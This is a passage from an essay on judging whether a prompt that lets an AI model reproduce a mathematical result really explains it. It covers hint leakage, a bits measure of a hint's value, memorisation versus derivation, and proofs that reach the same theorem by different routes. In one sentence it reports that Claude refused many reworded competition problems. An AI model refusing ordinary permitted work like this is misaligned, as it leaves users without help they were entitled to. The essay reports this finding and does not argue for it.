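In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on six open Erdős problems. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro either one-line or detailed instructions, with a limit of $150 per attempt. In the detailed version, they told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, and told the model that summarised progress between rounds not to endorse giving up. One attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six with the short ones. But the detailed instructions also described the available tools and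 set rules for handling the formal statement, so the improvement can't all be credited to encouragement.

Encouragement and content often come in the same prompt. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on randomly sampled conjectures, and its prompt for a second attempt forbade the model to stop just because a problem "is labeled open". The prompt also included notes from the first attempt, with candidate lemmas and a description of the remaining gap. If a run succeeded with that prompt, one would have to remove the notes and keep the encouragement to find out which had mattered. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt has the same problem, because most of it is about persistence but it also assumes that the conjecture is true.

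### How much a short hint can give away

People who write hints usually try not to reveal the answer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a model write hints at three levels, none of which was allowed to reveal the final answer. The first pointed to the key concept, the second gave more direction on the method, and the third gave substantial guidance but left the solver to finish. Withholding the final answer is useful when the answer is a number, but it offers little protection when the task is to prove a given theorem, because the solver already has the theorem's statement and a hint can still reveal the step that makes the proof work.

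The rule against spoilers can fail even when there is a separate answer to protect. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) collected people's reactions to generated hints and found recurring complaints that the hints leaked the answer, although they were supposed to avoid doing so. So SonOfLilit's request for a write-up "without spoilers" is weak evidence that the write-up had none.

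Counting a prompt's words doesn't show whether it contains the answer either, because a few words can be enough to change how a model approaches a problem. In *Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention* (2025), one model gave another short hints as it solved a problem. The hints ranged from 1 to 32 tokens, and the largest gain came from going from 1 token to 4. Improvement was slower after that.

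Which step the hint contains matters more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model pieces of a worked chain of reasoning, adding them one at a time. Depending on the test, the model solved 36 to 50 percent of the problems without a hint and another 23 to 33 percent with a few pieces. But more pieces did not reliably help, and only 25 to 32 percent of the problems, once solved, stayed solved as more were added. On other problems, an extra piece could turn a success into a failure, perhaps by distracting the model.

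A prompt may also dictate the technique. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a prompt that ended with an instruction to solve the problem by a stated method and a warning that a proof by any other method would receive no credit. How much this gives away depends on the problem. "Use induction" reveals little when the statement to be proved is about all whole numbers, but "use number fields of unbounded degree" would have given away most of the discovery in the unit-distance problem.

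### Measuring the gain in bits

It makes more sense to measure what a hint does to the success rate. Let q0 be the success rate without the prompt's content and q1 the rate with it. The gain is

log₂(q1/q0) bits,

so each bit is one doubling of the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 runs without the hint and half the time with it. The rate has risen 500-fold, and log₂(500) is about 9 bits.

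In an idealised case, a one-word hint might supply 9 bits. Suppose 512 techniques look equally promising but only one works. Each run picks one at random, and a run with the right technique completes the proof half the time. Without a hint, the success rate is 1/512 × 1/2, or 1/1,024. If the prompt names the technique, the rate is 1/2. The gain is log₂(512), or 9 bits.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to choose any of the 512 techniques. If it already chose the right one in one run out of 16, naming it would supply only 4 bits. The calculation also assumes that a run can try just one technique. If each run could try 64, the success rate without the hint would be 1/16, and the same word would supply 3 bits. The number of bits therefore depends on the model and its budget as well as on the prompt. The success rates with and without the hint must come from the same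 model with the same tools, budget and checker, and the runs must be independent.

The baseline prompt should keep everything except the content under test, including any encouragement. Suppose encouragement alone raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, and adding a mathematical hint raises it to 1 in 2. Encouragement then accounts for 2 bits of the increase and the hint for about 7. Someone who compared the full prompt with the bare problem would attribute all 9 bits to the hint.

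A more serious limitation is that the gain doesn't distinguish an explanation from an answer. The gain can never exceed log₂(1/q0), which is about 10 bits in this example. A prompt containing the whole solution would get close to 10 bits, and a prompt naming the technique gets 9. A high gain therefore means that the prompt helped a great deal, but someone still has to read the prompt to see how. A low gain is easier to interpret because it means the model could have done nearly as well without the hint, so the hint can't be what made the result possible.

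Estimating q0 is also expensive. At $300 an attempt and the 3 percent success rate that Adamczewski and Bloom found, each solved Erdős problem costs roughly $10,000. That rate is an average over many problems, but if we use it as a rough value for q0, a hint that raises the rate to one half has a gain of 4 bits. For harder problems, the baseline runs may all fail. Twenty failures are still consistent with a q0 of almost 14 percent, so a prompt that works half the time has a demonstrated gain of only about 1.8 bits. Demonstrating 9 bits at the same level of confidence would take about 3,000 baseline runs without a success, at a cost of $900,000. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a reproducing prompt.

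### An earlier form of the problem

Researchers encountered leakage years ago, when they asked models to explain their answers to much easier questions. One way to judge an explanation is by its simulatability, or how well a reader can use it to predict the model's answer. An explanation that repeats the answer would score very well on this measure.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, where the model answered "exhaustion" and explained that such runners are likely to be exhausted. The observer, which they call the simulator, was usually another language model. Write x for the question, ŷ for the model's answer and ê for its explanation. The expression 1[ŷ | x, ê] equals 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly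 from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The benefit of one explanation is then

1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x],

which removes the cases where the question alone was enough. Next, they sorted the explanations by whether the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. If it could, the explanation leaked. They averaged the benefit within the non-leaking group (LAS₀) and the leaking group (LAS₁), and gave the two groups equal weight:

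LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 90 leak. If the leaking ones raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the others don't raise it at all, the ordinary average gain is 27 points, but the LAS is 15.

The correction changed the ranking of real explanations. On a set of common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3 percent of the answers, compared with 90.1 percent for explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Human explanations also leaked, about 85 percent of the time on that dataset and 97 percent on another, as estimated with the simulator. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. But when crowd workers rated explanations,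 the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked. Readers may feel that a prompt explains a result partly because they find the result in it.

Whether leakage is detected can depend on whether a person or a language model checks for it. Three of the researchers played the simulator on 600 examples. They could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the language model had classed as non-leaking.

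To run the same check on a reproducing prompt, one could give a model the hints without the problem and see whether it can produce the result. The model should be a strong one, for the reason just given. The LAS score is harder to apply, because it averages over many examples and a reproducing prompt is only one. *RORA* (2024) points out that the score is also undefined when every explanation leaks.

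In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) later used a different baseline, an empty explanation that merely joins the question to the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one evaluator to predict the answer y from the empty statement b, and another to predict it from b and the real explanation r. The score is log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b), where g′ and g are the probabilities that the first and second evaluators give to y. The empty statements scored high on LAS but low on REV.

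REV is the published measure most similar to the bit measure, since both are logarithms of a ratio of probabilities. Unlike the bit measure, REV uses a baseline that already includes the answer, so an explanation gets no credit for repeating it. This would be useful in a test of prompts that reproduce results, but it is hard to apply there. A fresh run that already had the Jacobian map would succeed every time, so a better explanation couldn't improve the success rate.

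Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem by changing the question. Their predictor sees the model's original answer whether or not it sees the explanation, and has to predict what the model will answer in a slightly different case, such as a patient of another age. Repeating the old answer no longer helps. Their score divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

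(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations achieved 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement, and 5 to 15 percent of them misled every predictor. The equivalent test for a prompt that reproduces a result would be to try its ideas on a similar problem. This test is discussed later with the other controls.

Some attempts to block leakage have only moved it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. With no explanation or examples, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, largely by classifying the texts themselves. For the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method described "dentist" by words like "teeth" and another by words like "professor", yet both had the same average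 score, 0.712. An earlier study had tried to stop models from doing the classification themselves by replacing class names with labels such as Class_0. Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend always including such a deliberately leaky explanation in the comparison. Their advice also applies to prompts used as explanations, because if a prompt that just states the decisive step works as well as the proposed explanation, the rest of the explanation has not been shown to matter.

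### Choosing among many prompts

Someone who searches through many prompts may also find one that succeeds by chance. Suppose they run 1,000 worthless prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A successful prompt might look like an explanation, but the model would have been just as likely to succeed with any of the others.

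The remedy is to rerun the chosen prompt and ignore the success that led to its selection. In ten new runs, a worthless prompt of this kind has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a prompt that works half the time has about a 0.1 percent chance of failing every time. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish these two cases, but prompts that work less often need many more.

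*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows how much models' answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. The experiment ran two models on 255 puzzles written by people, then ran them again with the hints removed. 215 of the puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs. Accuracy on these moved by at most 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and a similar number from wrong to right. Someone who looked only at the puzzles that changed to right could have come up with an explanation for why the new prompt worked. On the 40 puzzles with hints, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of that loss came from puzzles with at least two hints.

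Rerunning a prompt doesn't help with leakage, and searching for a better prompt tends to make it worse. When a fresh run fails in SonOfLilit's procedure, the easiest way to prevent another failure is to put a little more of the answer in the prompt. Hase and colleagues anticipated this problem when they trained a model to write explanations for a simulator. They penalised explanations that let the simulator guess the answer without the question, because otherwise the model could have learned just to restate its answers. With one type of model, leakage fell from about 86 to 75 percent, but only one of four such experiments produced a statistically significant improvement in LAS.

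### Cutting a prompt down

One way to resist this pressure is to remove unnecessary parts of the prompt. Programmers have long used a technique called delta debugging to find a smaller input that still makes a program crash. It divides the input into pieces and checks whether any one piece alone causes the crash. If none does, it tries leaving out one piece at a time, then repeats the process with smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would prevent the crash.

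Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied this to prompts. They used worked examples totalling 1,749 characters to show a model how to turn descriptions of small Python functions into logical formulas. They counted a shortened prompt as successful only if the model gave the same formulas as with the full prompt on two test inputs, both the first time and on a repeat. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two levels of sampling randomness.

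On average, 65.3 percent of the characters could be removed. The figure ranged from 38.4 percent for one run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for one run of Llama-3.3-70B. Labels, constraints and formulas tended to remain, while notes on how consecutive examples were related were mostly removed.

The chosen prompts didn't always keep working. When the researchers ran each one ten more times, four of the six models matched the original output every time with no deliberate randomness, and three did at the other setting. Mistral's shortened prompt had passed the repeated check during the search, but with no deliberate randomness it produced one of the required formulas in only one of the ten runs. This is good evidence that two successes are not enough to show that a prompt works reliably.

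The shortest prompts also transferred badly. At the less random setting, Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens, but other models averaged roughly 49 percent accuracy with that prompt. A longer prompt of about 90 tokens from gemma-2-9b-it averaged 97 percent. One model's shortened prompt worked on none of the others. So a minimal prompt contains what a particular model lacked, which may be a poor guide to the ideas a person needs. Poor transfer is also a risk for outsiders who can test a prompt only on a substitute, because the prompt may not work on the closed model.

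The study covers one easy task with two test inputs, and the method would be much harder to apply to hard mathematics. Delta debugging treats each test as a pass or a failure. If a good prompt works half the time, a single test would reject it half the time, so every cut needs several runs. Fifty possible cuts with ten runs each would take 500 runs. The results in *Hint Tuning* also show that a longer prompt can fail where a shorter one works. The search may therefore stop when nothing more can be cut, even though a much shorter prompt would work.

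### Describing the task or the method

A prompt might pass all these tests even if the method it describes contributes little to its results. Comparing it with a prompt that describes only the task can check for this. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, made this comparison for 35 papers from a major software engineering conference, each of which had introduced a technique built around a language model. For every paper, they had a model write two prompts. Both described the task and included examples of inputs and outputs. One also listed the steps of the paper's method. They then gave each prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a single call without tools, and scored the outputs as the original paper had.

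The prompt without the method did better for 14 papers and the prompt with it for 12. For the other nine, each prompt did better on some datasets or measures. Describing the method made the prompts 80 percent longer on average but did not consistently improve the results.

Some tasks showed large effects that aren't visible in the averages. In one task, turning written requirements into formal logic, adding the method raised the score on one test set from 25 to 100 percent. In another, finding a security flaw in programs that run on blockchains, it lowered the score from 40 to 28. The original technique for the second task used software to trace how parts of a program depend on each other. Sonnet could read a description of that step but couldn't carry it out, and Salsabil and colleagues suspect that such instructions were only a distraction.

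These numbers call for some caution. Because the budget was $15 a paper, the researchers often tested only a sample of the data. They also ran no tests of statistical significance. Sonnet could also do many of the tasks reasonably well without being told how, unlike a model facing an open conjecture. Hints made a clear difference on Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's harder problem.

Still, the blockchain example matters for testing a reproducing prompt, because an accurate account of a method can fail to reproduce its result. If the original run relied on computer algebra, a long search or thousands of cooperating agents, a fresh run without them may fail even when the prompt describes the method correctly. To rule this out, the tester has to give the fresh run the same tools and computing resources, and for a closed model, perhaps only the company knows what those were.

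## Could the fresh run be recalling the result?

Even if the prompt contains no hints and the context is clean, the answer may have been in the model's training data. A fresh run could then succeed by recall, which means producing a result from training data or retrieved text instead of deriving it. The original run could have done the same. If it did, recall is the true explanation of the result, and a prompt that leads a fresh run through the mathematics gives the wrong one.

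### Ways for the answer to get in

Web search, leftover files and the notes that some chat products keep about a user can bring the earlier answer into a new conversation. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* how one of them reran his questions in a temporary session so that his earlier searches could not affect the answers.

Yao and colleagues tested the same agents without web access, with a search tool restricted to material public before January 6, 2026, and with the live web. All the solutions came after that date. In the resumed sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7 out of 40 without web access, 5 with the restricted search and 27 with the live web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4, 3 and 24. The older literature made no clear difference, so the gain with the live web came from finding the solutions themselves. Across all the agents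 and both kinds of session, 167 of the 181 live-web successes came from attempts that had fetched a source for a known solution.

Files can also reveal answers. Many of the benchmark's problem statements came from a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, and at least 35 of the original files recorded the answer to a problem that someone had since solved. Yao and colleagues kept the original files away from the agents and, in 47 of their own files, rewrote comments that hinted at an answer.

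A tester can switch off search and memory and empty the folder. But nobody outside the company can remove a result from a closed model's weights, or even check whether it is there, so the tester has to rely on dates.

### The order of dates

For a fresh run to count as a derivation, events should happen in this order:

1. The company finishes training the model used for the fresh run, including any later fine-tuning.
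2. Someone obtains the result for the first time.
3. Someone publishes it.
4. The fresh run takes place, with no access to anything written about the result since step 2.

A laboratory testing its own model could do the fresh run before publication, which would be safer still. Training has to end before the result exists, not just before it is published, because unpublished work can get into training data. OpenAI could not rule this out for Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on fluid equations, because the two had used its products.

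The Jacobian counterexample can pass this test. Fable 5 was public by June 9 and Alpöge announced the formula on July 19, so the model used in a fresh run of Fable 5 could not have been trained on the announcement unless Anthropic has changed the weights without changing the name. Later versions of Fable may well have been trained on it.

The test gets harder to run over time because companies train new models on the papers, forum threads and Lean files that contain the result. This is a particular problem for outsiders trying to explain a result from an unreleased model, because they have to use a substitute. By the time a public model is strong enough to reproduce one of OpenAI's October results, its training data may include OpenAI's papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduced the 68-problem benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, anticipates the same difficulty.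 Epoch's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and compare models on the rest.

Yao and colleagues require a solution dated after the model's cutoff, but they don't consider that enough to rule out recall. According to the solution materials, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 recently solved problems in their full set. A company may train its next model on the output of its last one, so they also exclude problems solved by a model of the same lineage. After both exclusions, 15 problems were eligible for GPT-6.1 Sol, and it solved 4 of them in the resumed sessions without the web. A test of a reproducing prompt can be less strict if it uses an unchanged copy of the original model, because that copy cannot have trained on its own later output.

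### Solutions that people had forgotten

It can be hard to find out when someone first obtained a result. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote in a post that has since disappeared that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom, whose website lists the problems, calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references that solved them. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on his site only means he does not know of a solution.

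Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". That seems unfair to the model, since the error was in the announcement. According to the account that Bubeck and colleagues published a month later, each prompt gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of a problem and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. GPT-5 returned generally accurate references.

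An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a result is new, because some of these solutions would have been very hard to find by keyword. The answer to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled problem 515 proved something more general and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem.

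The same mistake happened again within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas morning that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases more systematically. The researchers ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems listed as open, and 13 of its answers correctly addressed the intended question. The agent identified five of these solutions in the literature and produced another four that people later found in print. The remaining four seemed new, though nine had seemed new before the researchers finished checking the literature. They spent longer searching for earlier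 solutions than checking the proofs.

For the four rediscoveries, the researchers scanned the reasoning traces to make sure that the agent had not copied the published solution. They still could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". This might happen even without a paper on the problem itself. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

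*From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a community register of AI work on Erdős problems that lists 24 largely autonomous AI solutions for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. Barreto and a friend solved Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro in January. A forum user with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that nobody can prove that none exists.

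A case that Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan contributed to Bubeck and colleagues' collection is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 gave no source. Their question amounts to finding the smallest number r of graphs on the same n points such that every clique, meaning two or more points with all the edges between them, shares an odd number of edges with at least one of the graphs. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 proved that r must be at least n/2, rounded down. It turned the conditions into quadratic equations modulo 2 and applied the Chevalley–Warning theorem, which guarantees a second solution whenever the equations have one solution and their degrees add up to less than the number of variables. If there are too few graphs, the second solution is a clique that shares an even number of edges with every graph.

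Noga Alon had published the same bound, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced it without realising its source. This is plausible, but Chevalley–Warning is also a natural tool for such equations, and in other attempts GPT-5 wrote down the right equations and got only a weaker bound. The false starts made the conversation look like a derivation, but they are not good evidence of one. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. Anyone testing a reproducing prompt could run the same quick check.

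### Changing the names

If dates can't settle whether a model is recalling the result, one can alter the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the rationale for two kinds of change. A paraphrase keeps the answer the same, so a model that reasons should still get it right, while one that relies on memorised text may not. A small change in meaning alters the answer, so a model that reasons should give the new answer, while one that recalls may repeat the old one.

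*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of names alone. It used 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises where players prove basic facts of arithmetic in Lean, starting from the axioms for counting numbers. Li scrambled the names of all the definitions, operations and earlier theorems, so that a word like "add" could become a random string. The scrambling had six noise levels λ from 0 to 1, and the chance of replacing each character was λ^2.5, or about 2 percent at λ = 0.2, 28 percent at 0.6 and 100 percent at 1. The program also inserted and deleted characters. Five models tried each theorem five times at each level, using only the definitions, earlier theorems and proof steps supplied in the prompt.

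Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), but did not change significantly for GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five became slower. Li concludes that the last three, all reasoning models, maintained the same accuracy. That is a little too strong, since a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a modest drop, and GPT-5's p-value was close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

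A drop in performance under renaming shows that the model was using the names, but not what it was using them for. The names might have called up a memorised proof, or just reminded the model which facts were likely to be useful, as they would a human mathematician. Random strings are also harder to keep track of, and people would probably slow down and make more mistakes with them too.

Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that a model derived the proof. Scrambling leaves the logical structure intact, so a model could recognise ordinary arithmetic, translate the problem back and recall the proof. The extra time is as consistent with this as with a longer search for a proof. Li acknowledges the possibility, but reports that no model mentioned the original game or the standard axioms by name.

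Unfamiliar definitions cause more trouble than unfamiliar names. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his analysis textbook, which builds many concepts from scratch, and restated each using Lean's standard library. With eight attempts per exercise, GPT-5.1 solved 65 percent of the library versions and 52 percent of Tao's. Gemini 3 Pro solved 61 and 46 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 70 and 47 percent. Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to poor generalisation, since the two versions are mathematically equivalent, but Tao's versions may be harder to prove in Lean. The library already has thousands of lemmas about its own definitions, and a prover may have to rebuild some of them for Tao's.

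### Changing the problem

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the effects of renaming and deeper changes on all 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a US university competition, between 1938 and 2024. They made four renamed versions of each problem and one rewritten version, which changed the setting and answer but kept the plan of the proof. Across 18 models, the median loss was about 2 percentage points for renaming and 10 for rewriting. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5 percent on the originals to 38.6 on the rewritten problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4 to 63.5.

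If these models had memorised the texts of the problems, renaming should have hurt their performance more. The larger loss under rewriting could mean that they had memorised solutions but couldn't adapt them, but the rewritten problems may also be harder. In one example, the rewritten problem can be solved with the same plan as the original but requires harder algebra. The original asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of cones, and the ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. In the rewritten version, the ratio is the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

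*MemoReason* (2026) points out that in earlier tests comparing real with fictitious material, the fictitious questions could differ from the real ones in difficulty or structure. It uses pairs of questions built from the same template, which makes it easier to attribute a gap in performance to memory. Research mathematics has few such templates.

In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open-weight models on reversed maths problems. If the original problem says that a car covers 150 kilometres in 3 hours and asks for its speed, the reversed one gives the speed and asks for the hours. The results were mixed. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US school competition, one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 56.8 to 37.5 percent when the problems were reversed. On the 2025 problems, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score rose from 16.4 to 43.6 percent, so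 reversal can evidently make problems easier. The wrong answers are more informative than the averages, because some models answered the reversed question with the answer to the original, which is hard to explain except by memory or careless reading.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to changes in wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of AIME problems and found frontier models largely resilient, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. Changes made by experts can still lower accuracy sharply. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), edits that kept the correct answer the same cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on one problem from 70 to 20 percent. That is a single problem, and the edits were designed to find weaknesses.

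The cycle double cover prompt could be checked in a similar way, by asking for loops that use every edge exactly three times instead of twice and removing the instruction to assume that a proof exists. The new statement is false for any graph where three edges meet at a point. The loops would have to use those edges nine times in total, but each loop uses either none or two of them, so the total must be even. If a run produced the old proof with "two" changed to "three", we would know it was copying. Finding the contradiction would be weaker evidence, because it is easy to find and the run might still have recalled the original proof.

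### Results too new to recall

The more convincing control is a result that the model cannot have read. First Proof's organisers used unpublished solutions for this reason. In Bubeck and colleagues' collection, Bubeck used a paper too recent for GPT-5's training data. It concerns gradient descent, which looks for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. The question was how large the steps can be if no step is to bring a larger improvement than the one before, which makes the plot of the function's values at each step convex. The paper's first version proved that step sizes up to 1/L guarantee this, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible.

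Given only the first version of the paper, GPT-5 Pro proved a bound of 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the reasoning trace for web searches and found none. The weaker bound is good evidence against recall, because a model recalling the second version would have answered 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro's proof was also quite different from the one in the second version.

Another experiment in the collection comes close to testing a reproducing prompt. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca asked the same question about flat space first, then repeated the original question. This time the model found the symmetries that he had recently derived himself, in work he says it had no access to. The easier question seems to have been enough of a hint, but he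 tried each approach only once, so the difference could be luck. Lupsasca also thought the easier question might have helped the model retrieve something it had already learned.

There is now stronger evidence that the best models can do more than recall. Epoch AI reports that none of its 68 Erdős problems had a known solution as of August 2026. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers and tools such as computer algebra. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run. Epoch later reported extra attempts by the same model, with larger budgets and varying setups, which do not count towards the score. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four, while the other three took several tries. An existing solution is less likely to have been overlooked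 for problems this important than for obscure ones.

### What "pattern matching" could mean

Li asks whether models reason or merely do "semantic pattern matching" against their training data. That phrase can describe very different amounts of work. If a model answered problem 397 by remembering the Chinese olympiad question, that would be close to pure recall. Problem 750 took a small step beyond recall. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 found a paper about a graph in which any m points include nearly m that split into two groups, with no edges inside either group. Erdős had asked for a single such group of nearly m/2 points. The larger of the two groups is big enough, and GPT-5 used this to make partial progress on the problem.

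Recall is less likely for Problem 728, since nobody has found an earlier solution. But according to Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument closely follows earlier human ones. In the unit-distance disproof, OpenAI's model used established tools from number theory that, Quanta Magazine notes, no one had successfully applied to this problem before.

Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes AI systems as "still mostly rehashing techniques they absorbed from the existing literature". Human mathematicians do much the same. Timothy Gowers, who wrote part of Bubeck and colleagues' collection, calls a problem difficult when the "standard bag of tricks" in its area isn't enough, which implies that those tricks are enough for many other problems. If reusing known techniques counts as pattern matching, many human proofs are pattern matching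 too, so the label is little help in judging whether a model derived a result.

With a reproducing prompt, the fresh run can use known theorems and still derive the result, provided it did not already have the decisive step for that particular problem. For example, a run that works out how to use the 8-flow theorem has derived the cycle double cover proof, just as a person would have, but a run that reproduces OpenAI's three pages from memory has not.

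## If the fresh run derives the result, did the original run reason the same way?

Even if the prompt leaked nothing and the fresh run derived the result, the original run may have reached it by different reasoning, because most theorems have more than one proof.

The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof uses induction. The claim holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)². So if the claim holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

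Another proof uses a picture. Adding three dots in an L shape to a single dot makes a 2-by-2 square, and adding five more makes a 3-by-3 square. Enlarging a k-by-k square this way takes k dots along one side, k along an adjacent side and one in the corner, or 2k + 1 in all. Each successive odd number of dots therefore makes the next larger square.

Suppose a closed model has proved this theorem and its answer contains only the induction. The model may have started with induction, or it may have started from the squares and turned them into algebra for the write-up, or it may have calculated 1, 4, 9 and 16, guessed the pattern, and then looked for a proof. A prompt suggesting either nested squares or induction would almost always lead a fresh run to the theorem, so the prompts' success rates can't show which route the original run took. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence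 fits more than one explanation.

If the prompt named a method, the fresh runs' reasoning is also weak evidence of how the original run reasoned. Nearly every run given the prompt about squares will use squares, whatever the original run did.

### When two proofs count as the same

The two proofs above are not obviously different. The L shape contains 2k + 1 dots for the same reason that (k + 1)² equals k² + 2k + 1, so one could call the picture an induction drawn in dots. A third proof is more clearly distinct. If we write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n², and the sum is n².

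The mathematician David Hilbert drafted a problem about when two proofs are the same, but left it off his famous list of 1900. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) treats this as a question of degree and compares 19 ways of measuring the distance between proofs. The main test used five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In Euclid's proof, you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one. No prime on the list divides the result, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 31. Hillel Furstenberg's very different proof of 1955 uses topology to reach a contradiction about open and closed sets of whole numbers.

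Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes is far from Euclid's when proofs are compared by the earlier results they rely on, and most mathematicians would agree. But Nikolaou also ran the formal proofs as programs, giving each a finite list of primes and asking for one that was missing. Both returned the same prime, the smallest prime factor of the list's product plus one, so by this standard, which is also reasonable, the two proofs are identical.

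Lean can't settle the matter, because it treats all proofs of a given statement as identical.

People also have to make judgement calls when they sort solutions by route. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the different towers eight cubes high that a child can build from two red cubes, three blue and four green. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution used the fact that adding the leftover cube on top turns each tower into a unique arrangement of all nine, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), or 1,260. Another route is to count the towers separately for each possible leftover colour, which gives 280 + 420 + 560, again 1,260. GPT-5.4's solution started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of some colour. The researchers' coding scheme put this in the same family as the sum of three cases. That is defensible, but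 someone trying to find out how GPT-5.4 got its answer might want to separate the two.

A tester should therefore decide in advance how similar two lines of reasoning must be to count as the same. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to choose a standard that makes the reproduction look successful.

### Finding a result and justifying it

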